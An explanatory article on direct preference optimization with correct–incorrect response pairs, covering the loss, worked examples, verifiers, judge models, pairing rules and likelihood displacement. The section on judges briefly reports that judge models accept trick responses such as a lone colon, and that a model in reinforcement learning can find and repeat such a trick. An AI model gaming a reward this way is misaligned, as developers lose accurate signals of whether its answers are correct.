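# Preference fine-tuning with pairs of correct and incorrect responses

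## What a correct–incorrect pair is and how a model is trained on it

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in making a language model, when the model can already write fluent text. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair marked, and the model learns to favour answers like the better ones. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for customers of a fine-tuning service that the company is now winding down, tells them to give a correct and an incorrect response to a prompt and mark the correct one.

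In the guide's sample pair, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred response is that it is less cold than expected, cloudy in the morning and sunny later, with temperatures between about 57°F and 68°F (14 to 20°C). The non-preferred response is "It is not particularly cold in San Francisco today."

On a day with a high of 68°F, both answers are true, but the short one is less useful because it leaves out the figures the user presumably wanted. Later on the same page, OpenAI calls the two responses "ideal" and "suboptimal", which fit the example better than "correct" and "incorrect". The example also lists no tools, so a model that learned from it to answer in degrees would have no way to look up the temperature. Training on such pairs could make answers more specific without making them more accurate.

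Elsewhere "incorrect" has its literal meaning. If the answer to a maths problem is 12, a response that ends in 15 is wrong however well it reads. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) train models on both maths problems and everyday chatbot requests. For maths, they use a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known one, and pair a response that passed with one that failed. Everyday requests have no single reference answer, so they use another model to score the responses and pair the highest scorer with the lowest. An "incorrect" response can therefore be one that failed a test or one that is merely less preferred, and evidence about one kind of pair may not apply to the other.

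OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends preference pairs for matters such as tone and politeness, where several answers are valid, and suggests reinforcement learning for measurable tasks. Researchers also use preference pairs for measurable tasks such as maths. In both cases, they call the better response in a pair the *chosen* response and the worse one the *rejected* response.

### Log-probabilities, and what imitation leaves out

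A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write in essentially this form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

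Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term that in this setting means the model.

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.01. The probability of a response of several hundred tokens is so small that computers handle it badly, so everyone works with natural logarithms instead. These turn the product into a sum, here −0.693 − 1.609 − 2.303 = −4.605. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more likely response. Adding 1 to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.72. Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities because each token adds another negative term.

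Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use good answers. The developer collects prompts $x$ with responses $y$ worth copying, and training raises the log-probability of those responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, as the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the dataset.

That formula has no term for bad answers. Probabilities sum to one, so making one response more likely must make others less likely, but the data do not determine which. A wrong solution that shares most of the right one's wording may well become more likely too, since the same parameters produce both. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not repeat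 it in half of its answers. Likewise, a coding assistant has to understand common programming mistakes to fix them, but it should not write them.

Their experiments include a small test of whether training on the rejected responses helps. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, they took a model that had already been through SFT and trained it further on the chosen summaries alone, which did not improve it significantly. When they trained the same model on whole pairs, its summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is some evidence that the rejected responses help, but the set-up favoured that result. The chosen summaries came from a similarly trained model, so they were better than the rejected ones but not necessarily better than what the model could already write, and it had little to gain from imitating them. Training on the chosen responses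 alone might have worked well if they had come from a much stronger writer.

In practice, SFT usually comes before training on pairs. OpenAI advises customers to run SFT on some of their preferred responses first, so that the model already tends to give the right kind of answer when training on pairs begins.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Before the method that now dominates training on comparisons, developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces RLHF's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual pipeline, which starts with SFT. The resulting model then generates two answers to each prompt, and people pick the one they prefer. The developers use those choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and a response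 and returns a single quality score. Finally, they train the language model to generate responses that the reward model scores highly.

People supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers, so something must connect the two. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

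$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser", so $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores would change nothing. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

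In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, a reward model or a verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular version, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. For example, if correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and one answer in four is correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25.

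Left to itself, this process can go astray. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what its developers fitted it on, and a language model under pressure to score well may drift into text that is nothing like that. So RLHF subtracts a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference model. It is the average difference between their log-probabilities over responses that the model in training generates. The setting *beta* ($\beta$) controls the strength of the KL penalty, and a higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference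 model. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty also keeps the model's answers varied instead of letting them collapse to a single high-scoring response.

This arrangement takes a lot of computation because it needs several networks at once and the language model must keep generating new responses throughout training. Liu and colleagues list this computational load and unstable training as its main weaknesses.

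### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has the same goal but works without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues published it in 2023. Its short derivation explains the form of the formula.

It begins with the RLHF objective above. For any reward function $r$, the model that maximises that objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

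The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that all the probabilities sum to one. It is hard to use because the rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write, and even a rough estimate of it takes a lot of computation.

Rafailov and colleagues turn the equation round. Where others started from a reward and looked for the best model, they start from a model and work out which reward it would be best for:

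$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Then they put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where only the gap between two rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical for both and cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that two models can compute directly. Fitting it to the recorded choices, exactly as one would fit a reward model, gives the DPO loss. The loss is easiest to read with a shorthand, $g(y)$, for the gap between the two models' log-probabilities for a response:

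$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With that shorthand, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Piece by piece:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
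- $g(y_w)$ is the chosen response's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. Since the two start out identical, this is how much the chosen response has gained since training began. $g(y_l)$ is the same quantity for the rejected response.
- The first gain minus the second is the *margin*.
- $\beta$ scales the margin.
- $\sigma$ turns the scaled margin into a probability that the chosen response wins the comparison.
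- The minus sign and the outer logarithm turn that probability into a penalty, which is near zero when the probability is near one.

Writing $m$ for the margin, the loss on a single pair is just $\log(1 + e^{-\beta m})$.

Each training step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The push is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is large when the model still ranks the two responses in the wrong order and small when the margin $m$ is already wide. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they left this weight out.

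The loss has no term for why the chosen response won, so a person's taste and a failed unit test both enter training as the same kind of label. In all the original DPO experiments, the rejected response was less wanted rather than incorrect. The tasks were writing film reviews with a positive tone, summarizing Reddit posts, and giving helpful replies in conversation, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summarization, DPO did somewhat better than the standard reinforcement learning method, winning 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries versus 57%.

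Preference fine-tuning was later extended to answers that a program can check, but the derivation does not fit this case perfectly. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that judges sometimes pick the worse response. An answer-matcher that works properly never does, so a wider gap in reward always fits its labels slightly better, and no finite gap fits them best.

### A worked example

Suppose beta is 0.1 and one pair has the log-probabilities below. The starting values are invented, and only the changes from them affect the loss.

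| Response | Before training | After some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 |
| Rejected | −42 | −47 | −5 |

Before training, the model and its reference copy assign the same probability to every response, so the margin is 0. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so every DPO run starts with a loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.693, whatever the data.

After some training, the chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 5, so the margin is 2 − (−5) = 7. Multiplying by beta gives 0.7. The sigmoid of 0.7 is about 0.668, so the loss is −log 0.668, or about 0.403. The weight on this pair has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.33, so the pair will have less effect on later training steps.

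The chosen response is now about 7 times as likely as it was, and the rejected one about 148 times less likely. Yet because beta is low, the formula gives only a 67% chance that the chosen response is preferred. To reach 90%, the margin would have to be about 22. With beta at 1, a margin of 2.2 would be enough. Because beta multiplies the margin, a higher beta makes the loss flatten out at a smaller margin, which keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. OpenAI's service accepts values from 0 to 2, and its sample code uses 0.1.

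The margin depends on how much the log-probabilities change, not on which response is more likely. If the rejected response had started at −30 and the chosen one at −45, the same changes would leave them at −35 and −43. The loss would again be 0.403, but the model would still assign the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one.

The margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less likely. If the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 3 and the rejected one's by 10, the margin would again be 7 and the loss would be the same, but the model would be about 20 times less likely than before to write the answer marked as correct. Researchers call this drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement.

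### Where the responses come from

The formula doesn't specify where the two responses come from. Responses written by the model being trained are *on-policy*. Responses from another model or a person are *off-policy*. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes both responses and people label them, so the data is on-policy when training starts. But they expected many users to prefer existing public datasets. In that case, they suggest first running SFT on the chosen responses so that the reference model resembles whatever wrote the data. They did this in their dialogue experiment, where the pairs came from an unknown large model.

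An off-policy rejected response may contain a mistake that the model would hardly ever make, so training the model to avoid it gains little. On-policy pairs contain the model's own errors, but a model that never solves a given problem cannot supply the chosen response for it, and the correct response then has to come from another source.

Training methods also differ in when the responses are written. In *offline* training, the developer collects all pairs beforehand and the dataset stays fixed. In *online* training, the current model writes new responses as the run proceeds. Even pairs that were on-policy at the start become off-policy during an offline run, because the model keeps changing. Lanchantin and colleagues vary the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Refreshing at every step is fully online, and never refreshing is offline. They also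 try gaps of 5, 10 and 100 steps, which they call semi-online.

DPO can run at any of these settings because its loss does not depend on where the responses came from. GRPO, in the form they use, needs responses from the current model. They also point out that DPO's flexibility has a drawback, since there is no theoretical guarantee of how much a given fall in the loss will raise the expected reward, which is the average score of the responses the model generates.

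Online training also requires labels for each new batch of responses before the next training step can use it. A long run repeats this thousands of times, and human judges cannot keep up, so the labels have to come from a verifier or a reward model.

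## How answers are judged correct and sorted into pairs

A person or an automated system must decide which response is better before the two can form a preference pair. The criteria differ from task to task.

| Task | A response counts as correct when | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | its final answer equals the known one | an answer-matching program |
| Code | the program passes its tests | a computer that runs it |
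| Instructions with checkable constraints | it meets every constraint | a program, or a model with a checklist |
| Factual claims and summaries | the evidence supports each statement | a person or model that reads the evidence |
| Questions the supplied text cannot answer | it declines to answer | whoever removed the evidence, plus a model that spots refusals |
| Agent tasks | the whole run succeeds, or a single step is sound | a check on the result, or a model that reviews steps |
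| Open conversation | a judge prefers it | people or a model |

### Mathematics and code

A maths verifier compares final answers without checking the reasoning. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The program takes the answer that follows the reasoning, converts it to a standard written form with a library called Math-Verify, and compares it with the reference answer as text. If the texts differ, the library tests whether the two expressions are mathematically equal, so a response ending in 2/4 or 0.5 still passes when the reference answer is 1/2.

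A proof has no final answer to match, but a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. This check covers only the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. A person or a model has to judge a proof written in ordinary prose.

For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on some input and checks the result. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, sample eight programs for each task and keep at most one passing and one failing program. A program that mishandles one rare input gets the same label as one that does nothing right, so the researchers also test each function separately by inserting it into a correct reference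 program. In a training set of 6,573 programs, they found 1,428 conflicts in which the whole program passed but a function inside it failed its own tests.

Without an answer key or tests, developers can judge a solution by how well it agrees with other sampled solutions. In *Code Consistency Preference Optimization*, Tan, Mo and Zhang (2026) turn the steps of a solution into runnable code and score each step by the share of sampled derivations that reach it. A step that four out of five derivations reach scores 0.8 even if it is wrong, because the score measures consistency rather than correctness.

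### Instructions and factual claims

A program can check some instructions, for example by counting words to see whether an answer stays under 50 or by searching for a forbidden phrase. For a request like "Explain the main trend in this chart", the answer has to be read and judged. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) breaks such requests about images into a checklist for each prompt. Strong models draft the items, mark each as essential or additional, and give it a weight from 1 to 3. A judge model then scores the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item. It does this three times, and the median is used. A response with full credit on an item of weight 3 and half credit on one of weight 2 scores 3 + 1 = 4.

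The checklist also determines which responses can be paired. A chosen response may lose half a mark on at most one essential item. A rejected response must fail an essential item outright or lose half a mark on at least two. This excludes pairs in which both responses are sound and one is merely more detailed.

Factual claims usually count as correct if evidence supports them. A summary passes if the source document supports every statement in it. A true statement can therefore count as unsupported, for example when the document gives no date and the model adds the right one from memory.

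*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard to build pairs for training a model that fact-checks long answers. The model splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence where its confidence is low, takes notes, and labels each claim supported or unsupported. Models without this training tend to label unsupported claims as supported. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, did so for 89% of the unsupported claims in one test set.

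The researchers first trained their model to imitate 1,447 demonstrations. They then collected runs in which it had found enough evidence but still gave a wrong label. Each of these runs became a rejected response. To make the chosen response, they copied the run and corrected only the wrong labels, leaving the searches, evidence and notes unchanged. They then replaced the labels in both versions with placeholders and confirmed that the remaining text was identical.

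This gave 794 pairs. The correction changes "supported" to "unsupported" in 405 of them and "unsupported" to "supported" in the other 389. With only the first kind, a model could satisfy every pair by always answering "unsupported". On the full set, always answering "unsupported" satisfies 51% of the pairs, and always answering "supported" satisfies 49%. To do well on both kinds, a model has to base its label on the claim and its evidence.

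The DPO loss was also restricted to the label tokens. The two responses are identical up to the first corrected label, so everything before it cancels out of the margin. Later non-label tokens don't cancel exactly because the text before them differs, and the restriction removes their influence. After this training, a version based on Qwen2.5-7B accepted 34.2% of unsupported claims, down from 38.5%. Its average score across the two labels rose slightly, from 71.8 to 72.3, which would be unlikely if it had just started rejecting more claims of every kind.

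### When declining to answer is correct

A model that answers from supplied documents should decline when the documents don't contain the answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, made pairs to reward this behavior. They started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that answers it, and assembled six sets of ten passages per question. Three sets contain the answering passage and nine distractors. The other three contain only distractors, none from the same topic section, so the correct response is to abstain. Four models answered every question from every set, producing 2,400 responses.

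A judge model labelled the responses on four dimensions, the last three only for responses that attempted an answer:

- **Answer behaviour:** whether the response attempts an answer, abstains, or is unusable.
- **Faithfulness:** how far the supplied passages support it.
- **Correctness:** whether it agrees with the expert's reference answer.
- **Completeness:** whether it includes the rule, condition or exception that its conclusion needs.

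Each of the 600 combinations of question and passage set had four responses, which allow six comparisons, for a total of 3,600. If the answering passage was present, the researchers compared two responses on each dimension in the order listed, and the first difference determined which one they preferred. If it was absent, they considered only answer behaviour and preferred abstention. They discarded ties, which left 1,220 pairs.

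| What settled the preference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answering beat abstaining (answer present) | 610 |
| Abstaining beat answering (answer absent) | 347 |
| Faithfulness | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

Because the list puts faithfulness before correctness, a response that stays entirely within the passages but reaches the wrong legal conclusion is chosen over one that reaches the right conclusion but adds an unsupported detail. When the answering passage is present, even a wrong attempt is chosen over an abstention. Whether to answer determines the choice in 78% of the pairs, and legal correctness determines it in under 5%.

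Length is a further problem, since refusals are short. When an answer was chosen over an abstention, the chosen response averaged about 94 tokens and the rejected one 11. When the abstention was chosen, the averages were 12 and 104. A model could learn much about these pairs from length alone. Franzone and colleagues rewrote the refusals and other rejected responses to match the length and structure of proper answers while keeping their faults. Ministral-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, picked the better response 59.3% of the time before training, 61.9% after training on the original pairs, and 81.8% after training on the rewritten ones. The test pairs were rewritten the same way, so some of that gain may come from familiarity with the rewritten phrasing.

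### Agent runs and single steps

An agent takes many steps, such as searches or commands, before it produces a result. The simplest label marks the whole run as right or wrong based on the final answer. But a failed run may contain nineteen sensible steps and one bad one, and this label counts against all twenty.

Developers can label a single step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reaches a correct answer. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, object that developers treat these scores as the value of the step itself, although the scores depend on how the work continues. The same step would score higher if a more capable model continued from it.

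In *BOUND*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the outcome of a run with a review of its steps. They had a small model search for answers to 983 questions that each need several searches, and built 2,424 pairs from individual steps. The teacher was a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

When a run ended in a wrong answer, the teacher examined each step using only the information available at that point. If it found a definite mistake, it wrote a better step as the chosen response and kept the original as the rejected one. For example, a model looking for Einstein might come across the physicist Philipp Lenard in the search results and carry on searching for Lenard. Steps without a clear mistake gave no pair, so the model was not penalized for the sensible parts of a failed run. When a run succeeded, the chosen response was the first answer with enough evidence behind it. The teacher wrote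 a plausible but needless further search as the rejected response, so these pairs also teach the model when to stop.

To reduce the teacher's own mistakes, Niu and colleagues had it write a short brief before judging each step, covering the original target, the constraints, the evidence so far and what was missing. On 50 steps that they checked by hand, the brief cut false alarms from 4 to 1 among the 37 steps that were on track, but raised misses from 1 to 2 among the 13 that had strayed or were about to. Those counts are small, though the effect on training was larger. On BrowseComp-Plus, a difficult search benchmark, the model trained on pairs made with the brief answered 29.6% of questions correctly, compared with 21.2% for the model trained on pairs made without it.

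### Open conversation

Kim and colleagues name customer service, teaching and safety-critical decisions as areas where a reliable verifier is hard or impossible to write. In these areas, the label depends on a judge's preference, and many developers use a model as the judge because it is cheaper than paying people.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical example. For each prompt, the developers sampled four responses and had a judge model rate them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They paired the highest scorer with the lowest, and dropped the pair if one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The judge's instructions list usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity as criteria for this single score, so a response with an error could outscore a correct one by being more creative.

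### Pairing rules and their arithmetic

Labelling responses as correct or incorrect leaves open which ones to pair. If a model answers a maths problem eight times and gets five right and three wrong, each of the five correct responses can be paired with any of the three incorrect ones, which gives 5 × 3 = 15 possible pairs.

The simplest rule is to draw one correct and one incorrect response at random, so that every usable prompt contributes one pair. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one gives more data, but a prompt with four correct and four incorrect responses then yields 16 pairs, while one with seven correct and one incorrect yields only 7. Problems the model solves about half the time are therefore overrepresented. Responses also recur across pairs. With five correct and three incorrect responses, for example, each incorrect response appears in five of the 15 pairs.

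Some methods limit this repetition. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, a method for maths and similar tasks, uses a limited number of correct–incorrect pairs per prompt. Yu and colleagues keep at most four pairs per prompt and use each response at most twice. In the example, using each of the three incorrect responses twice would allow six pairs, so the limit of four would apply. When Yu and colleagues removed the reuse limit, their model's average score on an in-house benchmark fell from 61.0 to 59.3.

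More pairs from the same prompts may add little. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a small experiment on completing sonnets. With 65 pairs from 65 prompts, DPO scored 0.28 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on a measure of text overlap. With 325 pairs from 65 prompts, it brought no gain. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they give no evidence that more pairs per prompt help.

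Once a program has labelled eight responses, all 28 pairwise comparisons are available at no extra cost, whereas people who compare responses two at a time must be paid for each comparison. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating many responses, considering every possible comparison, and spending a limited labelling budget on those likely to improve the trained model most.

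A strong model creates a different problem because it makes too few mistakes. If it answers correctly 95% of the time and makes eight attempts at each prompt, the chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The chance that all eight are wrong is negligible, so about two thirds of the prompts give no pair.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts with no pair, at 95% accuracy | Prompts with no pair, at 50% accuracy |
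|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 44% | about 0% |
| 32 | 19% | about 0% |

These figures assume that every prompt is equally hard. In practice, a model with 95% accuracy gets most problems right every time and a few wrong every time, and neither kind yields a pair of correct and incorrect responses. The real share of prompts that yield no pair is therefore higher. More samples help only on problems the model gets right some of the time.

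Having a judge score every response avoids the shortage of pairs, because a developer can pair the best response with the worst even when all of them are right or all are wrong. *BEACON* (2025) includes a version with 16 responses per prompt, which drops a prompt only if all 16 scores are identical. The drawback is that the chosen response may be only the best of 16 wrong ones. Pairing best with worst also gives the widest quality gap. The experiments below cover whether a wide gap teaches the model more, and whether selecting pairs for variety helps.

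Researchers can also use scores to form several pairs from one prompt. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a dataset in which a model attempts 450 problems with eight strategies each, and a judge model scores the 3,600 attempts. The researchers derive 3,150 pairs for training a model to choose a strategy. That is seven pairs per problem, which is what pairing the best attempt with each of the others would produce.

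For problems the model never solves, people often write the correct response. A larger model first divided reference solutions into functions, and Nechnech and colleagues then added these solutions to the training data for two Qwen models. They left the solutions out for DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another family, because adding code it had not written made its results worse.

Developers can also make the rejected response by damaging a correct one, for instance by changing a number, removing a condition or inserting a false claim. This takes little effort, and the developer knows exactly what is wrong. The needless searches in the agent set are a variant of this method. But Yu and colleagues point out that such pairs are often off-policy. Franzone and colleagues collected errors that their four models made unprompted, rather than corrupting reference answers. For the fact-checking set,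 the researchers avoid the problem by starting with the model's own error and editing it to make the correct version.

### Correct answers that a verifier rejects

A verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Rule-based maths verifiers have very high precision but weaker recall. In tests reported in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), two common ones had precision that rounded to 1 on four maths datasets, while recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. Gupta and Joshi report that recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general science questions.

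When verifiers reject correct answers, the cause is usually trivial. *TinyV* (2025) sorts wrongly rejected answers into seven broad classes and finds that differences in language, formatting and notation are the most common. A verifier's settings also affect how many correct answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used verifiers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct rewrites of reference answers. One configuration also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

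The effect of a 0.9 recall on pairs depends on how often the model is right. Take 1,000 answers from a model that is right half the time. The verifier rejects 50 of the 500 correct answers and all 500 wrong ones, so 9% of the rejected answers are actually correct. If the model is right 95% of the time, the verifier rejects 95 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so 66% of the rejected answers are correct. Most pairs would then contain two correct answers and teach the model little except which notation the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi report a real case between these two, in which 38.5% of 226,000 responses that a verifier had rejected were correct.

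A verifier can use a model instead of rules to compare the answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) describes a test on about 50,000 answers from many subjects that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, had judged correct. A rule-based verifier accepted 22.2% of them, and a model trained as a verifier accepted 78.7%. The test included only answers that Gemini had accepted, so it did not measure how many wrong answers the trained verifier would accept. Gupta and Joshi report both kinds of error on a set of 500 maths problems: a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

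When unit tests err, they usually accept incorrect code. After researchers expanded the test suite of HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, by a factor of 80, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. But added tests can also be wrong. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair a weak test suite were defective and rejected the reference solution. To avoid this, Nechnech and colleagues keep a generated test only if the reference program passes it. They also tried replacing function tests with a model judge, but it reported too many failures, and training on its labels gave worse results.

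### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer will accept a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases into types. In one example, a model finds x = −5 when the true value is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x, so the final answer is correct. In another, the model divides by x without checking that x is not zero, which causes no error because x is 2. The paper uses "miracle steps" to mean jumps from an invalid derivation straight to the correct result.

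*PRIME* (2026) gives an example on which two verifiers fail. A response reaches "4pi" through a flawed derivation, and the reference answer is "4π". A rule-based verifier rejects the response because the symbols differ, but a model that compares only the answers accepts it.

The strict alternative is to check every step. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines a solution as correct only if every step is correct. The judge's instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) list guessing, skipped steps, and errors of logic and arithmetic as flaws. Such standards require a very accurate judge. If a judge wrongly faults just 1% of sound steps, a sound solution with 20 steps has an 18% chance of being marked incorrect.

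Current judges are less accurate than that on hard material. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a small test in which models with a plain prompt missed the false statements planted in proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. A more elaborate system that audited each step approved 8 of 11 valid proofs. One of its objections was technically right, because the stated condition allowed zeros on a matrix's diagonal, which the human expert had ruled out without saying so.

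Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, judge the quality of the reasoning separately from the correctness of the answer. They keep only solutions with a verified correct answer and have a judge model compare the reasoning in two of them at a time. Because a judge model can favour whichever text comes first, they run each comparison repeatedly in both orders and keep only consistent verdicts. They train a reward model on the resulting 103,000 pairs.

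Yu and colleagues compared checklists with checking only the final answer. From one model's own sampled responses, they built one set of pairs using only the correctness of the final answer and another using their checklists. The model averaged 81.1 on three image-question benchmarks before training, 75.8 after training on the answer-only pairs, and 82.7 after training on the checklist pairs. The comparison covers one model and one type of task, and checking answers has worked well elsewhere, but it shows that pairs built from accurate final-answer labels can still make a model worse.

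### Judges that agree and are still wrong

Model judges have weaknesses that answer-matchers lack. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon, or of an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. Llama-3-70B accepted wrong responses that used such tricks about 81% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6% of the time. Both models are old, but the survey finds that larger judges are not reliably safer. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained can discover such a trick and repeat it until it produces little else. The same can happen in online DPO, but not in offline DPO.

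Using several judges is a common safeguard. Franzone and colleagues had three more models relabel all their legal responses and rebuilt the pairs from the new labels. The preference stayed the same in 91.7% of the pairs and reversed in 1.2%. Most of that stability comes from judges rarely disagreeing about whether a response abstains. They agreed much less about faithfulness once the researchers corrected for chance agreement.

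Agreement among model judges is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much independent information as two. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that their judges' agreement cannot replace a check by legal experts, which their labels have not yet had.

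## What theory predicts for correct answers and for variety

Accurate labels are not enough to ensure that DPO makes the correct answer more likely. The reason lies in the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters. The loss on one pair, $\log(1+e^{-\beta m})$, has a slope of $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ with respect to the margin $m$. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants and vanish on differentiation. By the chain rule, each step moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

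$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The same factor multiplies the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one, so beta affects the size of the step but not their relative strength.

The loss depends on the two responses only through $m$. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen (correct) response by 5 and that of the rejected one by 12, the loss is the same 0.403 as in the earlier worked example, but the correct response is about 148 times less likely than before training.

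Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, state this freedom as a lemma. If a model minimises the DPO loss, so does any model that shrinks the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor and gives the freed probability to other responses. For example, if a model gives the chosen response 2% and the rejected one 1%, cutting these to 0.2% and 0.1% leaves the loss unchanged and moves 2.7% of the probability to responses that appear in no pair.

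Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, as another correct solution would, the best model for that version gives every response in the data, including the chosen ones, at most 37% of its original probability. The loss permits this outcome, but training does not necessarily reach it.

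### How a shared network drags the chosen response down

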